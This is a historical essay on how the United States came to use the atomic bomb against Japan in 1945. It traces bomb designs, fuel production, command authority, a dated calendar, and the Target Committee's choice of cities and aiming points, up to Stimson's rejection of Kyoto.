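# The 1945 decision to use the atomic bomb: how quickly a government committed a new decisive weapon

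## The bombs, the decision makers and the calendar of 1945

The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan, on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki on 9 August. Both came out of the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that the US Army ran with British and Canadian partners. The project's scientists had set off the first nuclear explosion, a test code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, 21 days before Hiroshima. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a short official history from the US Department of Energy, puts the deaths at Hiroshima at 70,000 at first and 140,000 by the end of the year. Japan surrendered on 14 August.

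Preparations for an atomic attack were well advanced before the first test, so the three weeks between the test and the bombing of Hiroshima do not show how long the American government took to decide. The device tested in New Mexico also had a different design and fuel from the Hiroshima bomb, and the president who received news of the test had held office for only three months.

### Two designs

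An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction grows into an explosion only when enough material is close together, an amount called the critical mass. A bomb therefore has to keep its fuel in a harmless arrangement until the last moment, then push it past the critical mass very fast. If stray neutrons start the reaction too early, the metal blows itself apart with little force, which engineers call a fizzle.

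The simpler design is a gun. Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, fired a projectile of uranium-235 down a short barrel into a target of the same metal, and the two pieces together exceeded the critical mass. Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, at first planned to build a plutonium gun as well, called Thin Man. The project made its plutonium by leaving uranium in a reactor, where some of the plutonium absorbed an extra neutron and became plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. In a gun, those neutrons would have started the reaction before the pieces met. The laboratory gave up Thin Man on 17 July 1944.

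At the time, a plutonium bomb could work only by implosion. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, held a small sphere of plutonium inside a much larger sphere of high explosive. The explosive squeezed the plutonium to a higher density, and because denser plutonium has a smaller critical mass, a sphere that had been too small to explode became large enough. The squeeze had to be even from every side. According to the Department of Energy's online history of the project, Seth Neddermeyer's early trials at Los Alamos did not achieve this, and implosion still looked like a long shot in the summer of 1944, although the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in late 1943 that faster compression would help.

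Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, quotes Kenneth Bainbridge, the director of the Trinity test, on why the implosion bomb was tested before it was used. Bainbridge said that a failure over enemy territory would have lost the surprise and might have left Japan with plutonium that it could recover. The test also showed that an earlier estimate of the bomb's power was much too low. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, had written in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), dated 23 April, that he expected an implosion bomb to equal 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. Two weeks after Trinity, Groves (1945), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, put the test explosion at 21,000 to 24,000 tons.

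The United States used Little Boy without a full-scale test for two reasons. The first was that Los Alamos was confident it would work. Carr, a historian at the laboratory, points out that its staff tested every component and that experiments with the Dragon machine proved that an explosive reaction would occur. He calls the result a mathematical certainty. Groves was more guarded in April 1945, when he wrote only that he did not believe a full-scale test would be necessary. The second reason was a shortage of uranium. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023) says that a single Little Boy took all the purified uranium-235 in existence. Groves expected a second gun bomb only towards the end of 1945, so testing the first in August would have delayed the use of a gun bomb by months. It is impossible to say whether Los Alamos would have tested one if it had had enough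 uranium for two.

### Fuel and the earliest dates

Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to separate it by its slightly lower weight. They used three methods and fed the output of two of them into the third. Slow production delayed the bomb. According to the encyclopedia article *Little Boy*, Los Alamos froze the gun design in February 1945, but the uranium projectile was not ready until 15 June and the target piece until 24 July, eight days after Trinity.

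Plutonium came from three large reactors at Hanford, Washington. Uranium cylinders spent about three months in a reactor before chemists could extract the plutonium from them. The first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944 and shut down within two days because xenon, a fission product, was absorbing its neutrons. DuPont, the contractor, had installed spare fuel tubes over some scientists' objections, and these gave the reactor enough extra power to overcome the xenon. Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945, and larger quantities from May. Without the spare tubes, the war might well have ended before the Trinity test and the Fat Man bomb were ready.

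Groves's forecast for the uranium bomb hardly changed, while his forecast for the implosion bomb moved by months. On 7 August 1944 he gave the Army chief of staff, General George Marshall, a timetable with a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and, if experiments went well, small implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year. By his April memorandum, the first implosion bomb for combat had slipped to late August. In *Plan of Operations* (Groves, 1945), dated 24 July, he expected it to be ready about 6 August at Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers would fly. The uranium bomb, Little Boy, fell on Hiroshima five days after the date Groves had given Marshall 343 days before the Trinity test.

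Under the July plan, about three more bombs would be ready in September and possibly seven in December. Groves had already proposed completing new uranium facilities by February 1946, in time for a war with Japan that many expected to last into that summer.

### Who had power over what

Franklin Roosevelt, president until his death on 12 April 1945, approved production of the bomb in January 1942 and set the rules of secrecy around it. Harry Truman, his vice president, succeeded him and could overrule everyone else in the chain, but he knew almost nothing about the project. According to Truman's memoirs, cited by the historian Peter Kuznick, James Byrnes gave him a first hint on his first full day as president. Truman received a proper briefing on 25 April.

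Henry Stimson gave that briefing, with Groves present for part of it. Stimson, the 77-year-old secretary of war, answered to the president for the whole project. He chaired the civilian committee that advised on the bomb's use and could remove a city from the target list. Marshall directed the Army's strategy against Japan, including the invasion, and issued the order for the atomic attack with Stimson. Byrnes held no office in the spring but sat on Stimson's committee. He became secretary of state in July, and from then on only Truman had more say over the terms the United States offered Japan.

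Groves ran the factories and the laboratory, headed the group that selected targets, and drafted the attack order that Stimson and Marshall issued. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, controlled the technical work and advised on targets and use, but he could not order or stop an attack. In the Pacific, the chain of command ran from General Carl Spaatz, head of the Army's strategic air forces there, to Colonel Paul Tibbets and the 509th Composite Group, the air force unit that trained to drop the bombs.

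### The war against Japan

By the spring of 1945 Japan had no prospect of winning. Its navy had virtually ceased to exist after the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944 (Malloy 2009, *Four Days in May*). American submarines were cutting off the home islands, and bombers were burning the cities. A raid on the night of 9–10 March levelled nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed about 90,000 people, according to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House on Monday, June 18* (1945); Gosling's figure is nearer 100,000. The air force planned to finish destroying every major Japanese city by 1 January 1946.

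None of this had produced a surrender. On Okinawa, the last large island before the home islands, Japanese troops fought from April until 23 June. According to the CIA's *The Final Months of the War With Japan*, Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had agreed in September 1944 to blockade and bomb Japan and then invade its industrial heartland. The first landing was planned for 1 November 1945 on Kyushu, the southernmost of the main islands. Truman called his military chiefs together on 18 June to learn about the campaign, according to McFarland (1945), in *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House on Monday, 18 June*. Wellerstein (2013), in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, summarizing the historian J. Samuel Walker's view of the field, doubts that Truman saw the bomb as an alternative to the invasion, although later accounts often present it that way. Nobody could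 know that the bombs would end the war, and planning for November went on.

The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, meaning surrender without negotiated terms. Roosevelt had announced this aim in January 1943 after meeting Churchill at Casablanca, but he did not hold to it with Italy, which negotiated terms that September. The hardest point for Japan was the emperor, because the demand seemed to allow the Allies to remove him. On 25 April 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, recommended that the government define unconditional surrender so that Japanese leaders would not take it to mean national destruction, but Truman left the demand unchanged.

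### The calendar

Most of the dates below come from Gosling's chronology and the documents in Burr (2005), *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection at the National Security Archive. The December 1944 entry comes from the US Army's history, *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*.

| Date | Days from Trinity | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | about −300 | Tibbets's squadron begins practice drops in Utah with dummy bombs |
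| 30 September 1944 | −289 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's leading science administrators, write to Stimson about the danger of an arms race |
| 30 December 1944 | −198 | Groves recommends telling certain Pacific commanders about the bomb |
| February 1945 | about −150 | Los Alamos freezes the gun design; the high command selects Tinian as the base |
| 10 March | −128 | Fire destroys much of Tokyo after the overnight raid |
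| 12 April | −95 | Roosevelt dies and Truman becomes president |
| 25 April | −82 | Stimson and Groves brief Truman |
| 27 April | −80 | The Target Committee, which proposes cities to Groves, meets for the first time |
| 7 May | −70 | Germany surrenders |
| 31 May | −46 | The Interim Committee, Stimson's civilian advisory group, discusses how to use the bomb |
| 18 June | −28 | Truman reviews the plan to invade Kyushu |
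| 16 July | 0 | Trinity |
| 17 July | +1 | Truman, Churchill and Stalin open their conference at Potsdam, near Berlin |
| 24 July | +8 | The last uranium piece for Little Boy is ready |
| 25 July | +9 | The strike order goes to Spaatz |
| 26 July | +10 | The Potsdam Declaration demands Japan's surrender |
| 6 August | +21 | Little Boy destroys Hiroshima |
| 8 August | +23 | The Soviet Union declares war on Japan |
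| 9 August | +24 | Fat Man destroys much of Nagasaki |
| 10 August | +25 | Truman halts further atomic bombing |
| 14 August | +29 | Japan surrenders |

### What "the decision" means

Officials gave very unequal attention to whether to use the atomic bomb at all, how and where to use it, and when to release it. Writers on 1945 usually combine these questions under the phrase "the decision to use the bomb."

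Malloy found no evidence that any high American official ever considered whether to use the bomb. Officials did argue over whether to hit Germany or Japan, which cities to target, whether to give a warning or demonstration first, and what to tell the Soviet Union. Two committees spent much of April to June 1945 on such questions.

The decision makers largely delegated the timing. In the strike order of 25 July, General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall, authorized Spaatz to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed visual bombing after about 3 August, and to drop further ones as the project's staff made them ready, so the bombing of Nagasaki needed no new decision from Washington. Truman signed no order on the use of the bomb, including this one, though Malloy thinks he almost certainly discussed it beforehand. He took control of the timing only on 10 August. Groves (1945),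 *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, had reported that a third bomb could be ready within about a week, and Marshall replied on the same sheet that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority.

Historians disagree about Truman's part partly because they use the word "decision" differently. Burr cites Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, who hold that Truman made a real decision among forms of diplomacy and warfare, and Robert Norris, who calls it "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb." A president could make a decision in Norris's sense without ever asking whether to use the weapon.

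The 21 days from Trinity to Hiroshima may be the time leaders took to commit themselves to using an atomic bomb once they knew that one worked. Alternatively, the government may have committed itself long before it had proof, and the 21 days may mostly be the time it took to finish and transport a different bomb from the one tested, on a year-old schedule, plus some days of bad weather over Japan.

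## 1941 to April 1945: planning for use before the bomb existed

On 9 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to restrict discussion of atomic bomb policy to six men. *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945), a memorandum written to brief Truman, lists them as Roosevelt, Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Bush and James Conant. Bush had trained as an engineer and Conant as a chemist, but the group included none of the physicists working on fission. Those physicists could advise Bush on whether a bomb would work but had no standing to advise on what the country should do with one.

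Roosevelt also kept some questions from the group. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the account the government released after Hiroshima, the members understood when they met on 16 December 1941 that international relations were the president's business. In June 1942 the group recommended greatly expanding the work, and Roosevelt agreed. In their report to him that month, Bush and Conant described the plants in detail and predicted a bomb by early 1944, but they did not discuss whether the United States would drop the bomb, threaten to drop it, or hold it to deter Germany.

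Groves made the working circle even smaller. The Marshall Foundation (2023) quotes a recollection that when Stimson and others met to organize the project in September 1942, Groves told Stimson that a committee of nine would guarantee failure and that three was the limit. The resulting Military Policy Committee had Bush as chairman, Conant as his alternate, General Wilhelm Styer for the Army and Admiral William Purnell for the Navy. Bush addressed the committee's December report, *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942), only to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall. He wanted at least $315 million from Congress and instructions from the president on exchanges with Britain and on postwar relations. By April 1945 the War Department had told seven members of Congress about the project's general purpose.

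This secrecy kept the bomb out of ordinary military planning. According to the U.S. Army's history (1957), strategic planners never took atomic weapons into account, and a brigadier general who innocently suggested that the Army look into atomic energy was intensively investigated. The officers responsible for comparing ways to defeat Japan therefore could not include the bomb in their comparisons.

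### The fleet at Truk

The Military Policy Committee discussed a target for the first bomb on 5 May 1943, at the end of a long agenda of plant schedules, heavy water and contracts. According to Groves's minutes, the general view was that the best target would be a concentration of the Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, a naval base in the Caroline Islands. Styer suggested Tokyo. Someone objected that the bomb should be dropped over water deep enough to prevent easy salvage if it failed to go off. The five men present chose Japan over Germany for a similar reason, because they thought the Japanese were less likely to learn anything from the bomb.

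In *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* (2007), Malloy calls this the first high-level American discussion of nuclear targets and finds no sign that concern about radiation or civilian deaths affected it. The members discussed where to use the bomb and took for granted that they would use it. The recorded objection to Tokyo was that the Japanese might recover a dud there.

Bush raised the subject with Roosevelt in June. He wrote to Conant afterwards that they had briefly discussed using the bomb against Japan or its fleet, but that he doubted he had made the president see how a Japanese target would change the programme's emphasis. Malloy writes that targeting then almost vanished from Washington's agenda until the spring of 1945.

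### How Los Alamos came to build a weapon for cities

At the same meeting in May 1943, the committee agreed that Navy Commander William Parsons was the best engineer for Los Alamos. He became head of the laboratory's Ordnance Division, which had to turn the physicists' calculations into a bomb that an aircraft could deliver. Malloy has reconstructed the division's work from its internal memoranda.

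The laboratory first studied attacks on ships and harbours, presumably because the committee preferred Truk. In the autumn of 1943 Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and John von Neumann estimated that an explosion in the air would do very little damage to a fleet, although its radiation would kill people within two-thirds of a mile. The shock from an underwater explosion might damage ships up to two miles away, but perhaps only up to 300 yards away in a shallow harbour. By November Parsons's staff were designing five weapons, including underwater versions of both the gun and the implosion bomb. They considered fitting the gun bomb into the space of a torpedo and ran tests in a pond.

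Oppenheimer thought this was too many designs. On 27 December he recommended postponing the underwater work, which looked harder to engineer. Parsons resisted at first but gave way early in 1944. The two men apparently did not consult senior officials in Washington, who wanted a usable bomb quickly and so had indirectly encouraged the choice.

They were left with a bomb that would explode in the air, and several practical considerations then led them towards cities:

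- An explosion well above the ground spreads its blast over a wide area. The blast wrecks houses and light factories but does much less to bunkers, armoured vehicles or warships.
- The aircraft had to drop the bomb from about 30,000 feet to have a chance of escaping the explosion, and from that height its crew could easily miss a small target.
- The air forces usually made up for poor aim by sending more aircraft. With only a few very expensive bombs, they could not do that.
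- A large Japanese city was easy to find, contained many light buildings, and was big enough that even a badly aimed bomb would destroy a great deal.

In May 1944 Parsons told Groves that he meant to set the height of the explosion to damage the greatest number of "dwellings and factories" beyond repair. By December the only question he had left was which Japanese city to attack first. Groves had received reports throughout, and Conant had heard damage estimates on visits to the laboratory in the summer of 1944. Malloy suggests that Stimson and Marshall either did not see what the design implied or expected to return to the question later.

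Many historians attribute the choice of cities as targets to the conventional bombing that came before it. Malloy replies that the American air forces turned to deliberate area bombing only in late 1944 and early 1945, after Los Alamos had settled on its design. The dates support him on the design, but they are weaker evidence for his larger suggestion that the assumption of city targets began at Los Alamos, because Styer had proposed Tokyo before Parsons had the job. The laboratory did stop work on the only version of the bomb meant for use against ships, more than a year before senior officials argued about targets.

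### Aircraft and crews

Preparation of the aircraft began at about the same time. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official air force history edited by Wesley Frank Craven and James Lea Cate, dates the choice of the B-29, a new long-range bomber, to September 1943 at the latest. Work on modifying the B-29s began early in 1944, with a goal of fifteen aircraft. The changes were substantial but not radical, because the designers made the bomb fit the aircraft.

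General Henry Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, chose Tibbets to lead the unit in the summer of 1944. Tibbets picked Wendover Field in Utah as its base, and a bomber squadron already in training moved there in September. On 17 December he activated the 509th Composite Group, built around that squadron. The group had its own transport aircraft, engineers and military police so that it would depend on outsiders as little as possible. Its authorized strength was 1,767 officers and men, of whom only Tibbets knew the mission.

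In January 1945 ten crews went to Cuba to practise bombing from very high altitude and flying long missions over water. They did not practise the formation flying that other bomber crews needed, because a lone aircraft would drop the bomb. The group was thus training for a single kind of attack. When the crews reached the Pacific, they flew practice missions with ordinary bombs against Truk, which American forces had long since bypassed. The group's existence did not oblige anyone to order an atomic attack, and the same crews could have been used to back up a threat. But after December 1944 a president who wanted to leave the bomb unused would have had to hold back a unit that the Army had created to drop it.

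The Army's history states that the planners had also drawn up a list of Japanese targets by the end of 1944, but this is doubtful. The pages it cites from the air force history deal with aircraft, training and practice raids, and Malloy found that the air force took no part in atomic targeting before late January 1945.

### The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park paper

In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent." This gave Britain a formal veto over American use of the bomb. The clause set no conditions for giving or refusing consent and did not require the Americans to submit a target or a plan.

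Britain gave the required consent on 4 July 1945, 12 days before Trinity, at a Pentagon meeting of the Combined Policy Committee, which the two leaders had set up under the agreement. The minutes (Combined Policy Committee, 1945) cover the matter in two short paragraphs. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson said that his government concurred in the use of the weapon against Japan, and that Churchill might wish to discuss it with Truman at the coming conference near Berlin. The committee took note. Wilson attached no condition about cities, warnings or the number of bombs. Stimson, who chaired the meeting, was already speaking of the bomb's probable use within a few weeks of the conference. The clause brought the question of use before the two governments only when American preparations were nearly complete.

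Roosevelt and Churchill came closest to a joint statement on using the bomb in September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Their aide-mémoire, a short record of the conversation, is dated 18 September, but a marginal note corrects this to the 19th. They wrote that once a bomb existed, "it might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese." They also wanted Japan to receive a warning that such attacks would go on until it surrendered. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had appealed to both men for international control of the bomb. They rejected the idea of telling the world about it in the hope of achieving such control, and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities. The full text appears as Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*.

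"Might perhaps" is a double hedge, and "mature consideration" implies that the two men had not finished considering whether to use the bomb. They did not settle who would consider it further, when, or whether the target would be a fleet or a city. The warning was about repeated bombing, so they could have issued it after the first bomb as easily as before. Malloy takes the conditional wording as a sign that top leaders were paying little attention to the question, not that they firmly opposed using the bomb.

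The paper could not have guided officials much in any case, because after Roosevelt's death the responsible Americans had no authenticated text of it. Stimson had to ask the British for a copy. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* enclosed a photostat that a trusted officer had flown out.

### Proposals not to use it

Before April 1945, a few people raised in writing the possibility of not using the bomb in battle. The earliest were Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain whose calculations in March 1940 helped to start the Allied programme. Malloy recounts their warning that the bomb's radioactivity would probably kill many civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country."

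In May 1944 Norman Ramsey, one of Parsons's deputies at Los Alamos, asked him whether the most effective use of the first bomb might be a demonstration over nearly uninhabited territory. In September Parsons told Groves about a more far-reaching proposal from people in "high and responsible quarters," whom Malloy could not identify. They had proposed that if the United States was winning anyway, it should set the bomb off in an American desert in front of foreign observers, which would have allowed the wartime project to end without an attack.

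Parsons rejected a demonstration as an invitation to "a political and military fizzle." He argued that an explosion a thousand feet above Times Square would impress people, but that one in an empty desert would disappoint them, as would its crater. He based this on what he had seen at Port Chicago in California, where a munitions explosion had wrecked a naval depot that July. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves in October that he agreed completely. The two men in charge of designing and building the weapon opposed a demonstration months before any committee in Washington considered one.

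On 22 September 1944, three days after the Hyde Park meeting, Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should use the bomb against Japan or test it at home and only threaten to use it. Bush thought the question needed careful study but could wait, because a threat would be unwise until the country could carry it out. Roosevelt agreed. A week later Bush and Conant tried and failed to interest Stimson in a demonstration of the bomb as part of a plan for international control.

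Stimson wrote in 1947 that from 1941 to 1945 he never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest that the United States should not use atomic energy in the war. This may be literally true, since Bush and Conant had proposed a demonstration and Stimson was not Roosevelt's only adviser. But he was defending the bombings when he wrote it, and Roosevelt's question to Bush shows that Roosevelt, at least, had treated use as an open question. Oppenheimer recalled more conditionally in 1954 that the scientists had always assumed the government would use the bombs if it needed them. Several people had therefore mentioned the possibility of not using the bomb, but no surviving paper from the policy group before 25 April 1945 sets out the case for non-use beside the case for use.

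### The forecast and the new president

On 30 December 1944 Groves told Marshall to expect the first bomb about 1 August 1945, the same date he had given nearly five months earlier. The memorandum is in the U.S. State Department's *Entry of the Soviet Union into the war against Japan*, a set of documents from before the Yalta conference. The first bomb was dropped on 6 August, five days after the date Groves had estimated.

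Groves predicted the implosion bomb's schedule less accurately. His April 1945 memorandum allowed for a second test by 1 August, then one bomb every ten days from late August. The laboratory needed no second test, and the 509th dropped Fat Man before the first of those bombs was due. Groves based his operational plan on the gun bomb, which he considered more certain and more powerful. The date of the first attack therefore depended mainly on the supply of uranium, and a failure at Trinity would not necessarily have changed it.

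Groves and Stimson also saw Roosevelt on 30 December, during the German offensive in the Ardennes. Many years later, Groves said the president had told them he was willing to use the bomb on Germany. Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* retells this story, but it appears in neither Groves's notes of the meeting nor Stimson's diary. Malloy found only one wartime reference to a German target after May 1943, in which Conant suggested retaliating if Germany used radioactive poisons. If Groves remembered correctly, Roosevelt had become more willing to use the bomb since September but did not know that his planners had long since settled on Japan.

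Stimson discussed the project with Roosevelt for the last time on 15 March 1945. According to the Army's history, they talked mainly about the effects of using the bomb, not whether to use it. Roosevelt died on 12 April without leaving Truman any instructions on the subject.

Stimson and Groves briefed Truman on 25 April. Stimson told him that within four months the country would probably have "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history." Groves opened his report by calling the bomb a prospective "decisive factor in winning the present war more quickly." He also wrote that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan." That had been true for the previous two years, but the project began as a race against Germany. Groves added that the first members of the 509th were about to leave for their overseas base.

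Malloy finds that the briefing did not cover targets or a demonstration, and that Truman seemed most concerned with how the bomb would affect relations with the Soviet Union. According to an essay at Not Even Past, a history website, nobody knows how much of the two papers Truman absorbed. He approved Stimson's proposal for a committee to advise on the questions the bomb raised. Two days later, before that committee existed, the Target Committee met for the first time and began looking for large urban areas at least three miles across.

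## April to June 1945: the Target Committee and the Interim Committee

Between late April and early June 1945, two groups gave advice on the first atomic attack. Groves's Target Committee chose cities and planned the mission. Stimson's Interim Committee dealt mainly with atomic energy after the war but also advised on how to use the first bomb. The two groups described the target differently, but both had made their recommendations by 1 June, 45 days before the Trinity test.

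### The search for an undamaged city

The Target Committee first met at the Pentagon on 27 April. According to Malloy, the Army Air Forces sent General Lauris Norstad, Colonel William Fisher, Tibbets and two scientists, David Dennison and Robert Stearns. The Manhattan Project sent von Neumann, the British physicist William Penney, Norman Ramsey, Bright Wilson, and two officers, Colonel Lyle Seeman and Major Jack Derry. Derry wrote the notes. Groves attended the start and left most of the meeting to his deputy, General Thomas Farrell.

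Groves had been thinking about targets since late 1944. Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015) describes the requirements he gave the members. He wanted a place that mattered to the Japanese, so that losing it would weaken their will to fight. It had to have some military significance, such as munitions factories or troops. It also had to be mostly intact, so that the damage would show what the bomb could do, and large enough for a weapon of that power.

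The committee needed an intact city, which put it in competition with the air force, and the air force was unlikely to save any for the Manhattan Project. The committee ranked Tokyo low because it was "now practically all bombed and burned out." It picked seventeen areas for study, including Nagasaki, and noted that Hiroshima was the largest untouched target not on the bombers' priority list. Groves's requirement that the target be intact also conflicted with his requirement that it be important, because the air force probably did not consider a large city very important if it had left it alone until the end of April 1945.

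### The graded list

The Target Committee held its second meeting in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May. The minutes, in Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945), are much fuller than any surviving record of the Interim Committee's discussion of targets. Twelve men attended on the first morning, eight of them scientists. Oppenheimer presented an agenda of eleven items, which ranged from the height of the explosion to rehearsals but did not include whether to attack.

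Stearns had surveyed possible targets against three criteria. Each site had to be an important target in an urban area more than three miles across, vulnerable to effective blast damage, and likely to remain unbombed until August. He had found five that the air force was willing to reserve unless something unforeseen happened. Derry and Ramsey reported his grades and reasons to Groves in *Target Committee Recommendations* (1945).

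| Target | Grade | Points in favour | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | AA | A million people; former capital; industries moving in from bombed cities; an "intellectual center" | None listed |
| Hiroshima | AA | Army depot and port in the middle of an industrial city; easy to find by radar; nearby hills likely to focus the blast | Rivers made it a poor target for fire |
| Yokohama | A | Aircraft, machine tools, docks and oil refineries; far from the other targets, so useful in bad weather | Water divided the main target areas; the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Japan |
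| Kokura Arsenal | A | One of Japan's largest arsenals, about 4,100 by 2,000 feet, with urban industry around it | None listed |
| Niigata | B | A port of growing importance, with machine tools and oil refineries | None listed |

The members recommended the first four, in that order. They also discussed bombing the emperor's palace in Tokyo but agreed not to recommend it. They left that decision to the authorities on military policy, though they asked for information on how well the bomb would work against the palace. They treated the choice among cities of hundreds of thousands of people, however, as a technical matter that they could settle themselves.

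The members agreed that psychology was of great importance in choosing a target. They wanted the greatest psychological effect against Japan and a first use spectacular enough for other countries to recognize the weapon's importance once the United States announced it. They thought Kyoto's people were more intelligent than others and so better able to understand the bomb's importance. Hiroshima's advantage was that a single bomb might destroy a large fraction of the city.

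The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) connects the second aim to the Soviet Union. This is plausible, since Stimson and Truman both had it in mind that month, but the minutes do not name any foreign audience. Malloy considers the whole discussion shallow. The members never examined how fear among Kyoto's residents would make the government in Tokyo surrender. In his view, technical reasons had already led them to cities, and psychology only helped them choose among the candidates.

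The Target Committee's decision on military targets supports him. The members agreed that any "small and strictly military objective" should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage. The only reason they gave was that a badly placed bomb might otherwise be wasted. The requirement ruled out an isolated base or fleet.

### Planning around an unknown explosion and uncertain weather

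The first item on the Los Alamos agenda was how high above the ground the bomb should explode. The members wanted a blast pressure of 5 pounds per square inch, enough to wreck ordinary houses, over as wide an area as possible. The best height for this depended on the bomb's power, which they could not predict. An explosion 40 percent below the best height or only 14 percent above it would reduce the area of damage by a quarter, so it was safer to assume a weak bomb and set it to explode lower.

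In May, the Target Committee considered explosive yields equal to 5,000 or 15,000 tons of high explosive for Little Boy and planned on the lower figure, which meant a detonation height of 1,550 feet. For Fat Man, it considered 700, 2,000 and 5,000 tons and provisionally chose 2,000. The committee asked for fuses with four settings between 1,000 and 2,400 feet and planned to use the Trinity test results to choose the setting for Fat Man. The minutes don't mention the test anywhere else, and the committee did not make the attack conditional on its result.

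Most of the remaining planning concerned the weather. The members agreed that the crew should aim by eye if at all possible, since they did not trust radar to be accurate enough. The mission would wait for a good forecast over at least one of three alternative targets, and the members estimated a 2 percent chance of having to wait more than two weeks. Weather aircraft would fly to all three so the crew could change targets in the last hour of the flight.

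Because the mission might have to wait for the weather, the members wanted to be able to hold the bomb in readiness for at least three weeks and prepare it at 12 hours' notice. They foresaw no difficulty in this. Even before the test, then, their plan allowed for a delay between readiness and attack, and left its length to the forecasters. The minutes do not mention anyone asking Washington for permission during those 12 hours, although a technical summary might leave out such a step.

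If clouds covered the target, the aircraft was to bring the bomb back. The crew could drop it by radar only if the aircraft was unlikely to get home and land safely, or if it was essential to attack that day. The members accepted the risk of landing with a live bomb because they thought that a crash was unlikely and that, if one happened, it was unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion.

An emergency with Little Boy was harder to plan for. Water leaking into the bomb would start a nuclear reaction, so the crew could not drop it in the sea. The members knew of no land near the base that was dry enough, soft enough and far enough from important American installations. The best procedure they could suggest was to remove the gunpowder from the bomb and then crash-land. They planned to test whether a crew could remove the gunpowder in flight.

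They also considered sending bombers to start fires immediately after the explosion, which would probably paralyse the city's firefighters. They preferred to wait until the next day, partly to avoid possible radioactive clouds and partly to photograph the damage from the atomic bomb alone. For practice, the project could ship about 30 "pumpkins", ordinary high-explosive bombs in the shape of Fat Man, in June and perhaps 60 in July. Rehearsals in the Pacific, with weather aircraft and fighters, were to begin in July.

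### Aiming at the centre

The Target Committee held its third and last meeting at the Pentagon on 28 May. Its list was now Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata, the three cities that the air force had been under instructions since 15 May not to bomb. Yokohama was no longer on the list, and American bombers burned much of the city the next day. OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, includes Kokura Arsenal in a late-May list of four targets, but the minutes of 28 May name only three.

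The members made three recommendations about where in a city the bomb should fall:

- They would not specify aiming points in advance. The unit at the base would choose them once it knew the weather.
- They would disregard the industrial areas as precise targets, because in these three cities such areas were small, scattered and on the outskirts.
- They would try to place the first bomb in the centre of the city, without counting on one or two later bombs to complete the destruction.

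According to Malloy, the reasoning was that a bomb aimed at a factory on the edge of a city might miss the city altogether, and that even an accurate one would hit fewer of the light buildings its blast could best destroy. Aiming at the centre would solve both problems, but it would probably spare the most important war plants, which were the main military reason for attacking these cities. It would also put the greatest damage where the most people lived.

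### Stimson rejects the list

Neither Stimson nor Marshall knew of these recommendations when they discussed the bomb on 29 May. This was partly because the members had agreed at Los Alamos to keep copies of the minutes only in the offices of Groves, Oppenheimer and Parsons, and Groves intended to take the final recommendations to Marshall later.

At 9:20 on the morning of 30 May, Stimson's assistant Harvey Bundy telephoned Groves and told him to come right away. In Groves's account, Stimson asked for the target report, and Groves tried to put him off by saying that he would rather discuss it with Marshall first. Stimson answered that he himself was "the kingpin" on this matter and told Groves to send for the report. While they waited for it, Stimson called Marshall in.

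Stimson objected above all to Kyoto as a target. He had visited the city in the 1920s and knew it as the old capital and the centre of Japanese culture. According to Groves, Stimson said the choice of targets should take account of the historical position the United States would occupy after the war. Two weeks earlier, Stimson had written to Truman that the rule of sparing civilians should apply "as far as possible" to any new weapons.

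It is unclear how much Stimson rejected besides Kyoto. His diary records only a very thorough talk about how to use the bomb against Japan, and Groves's memoir concentrates on Kyoto. Malloy points to a note Groves sent Norstad straight after the meeting, which said that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto." Norstad then told General Arnold that the targets had been disapproved, without mentioning Kyoto. Malloy concludes from this that Stimson and Marshall probably objected to the whole approach of destroying a city.

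The wording supports the reading that Stimson rejected all three cities, Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata, but his objection had little lasting effect on the last two. Both were on the list that Groves showed Marshall on 13 June, with Kokura Arsenal in Kyoto's place. If Stimson did object on 30 May to aiming at city centres, no one has found an instruction from him against it.

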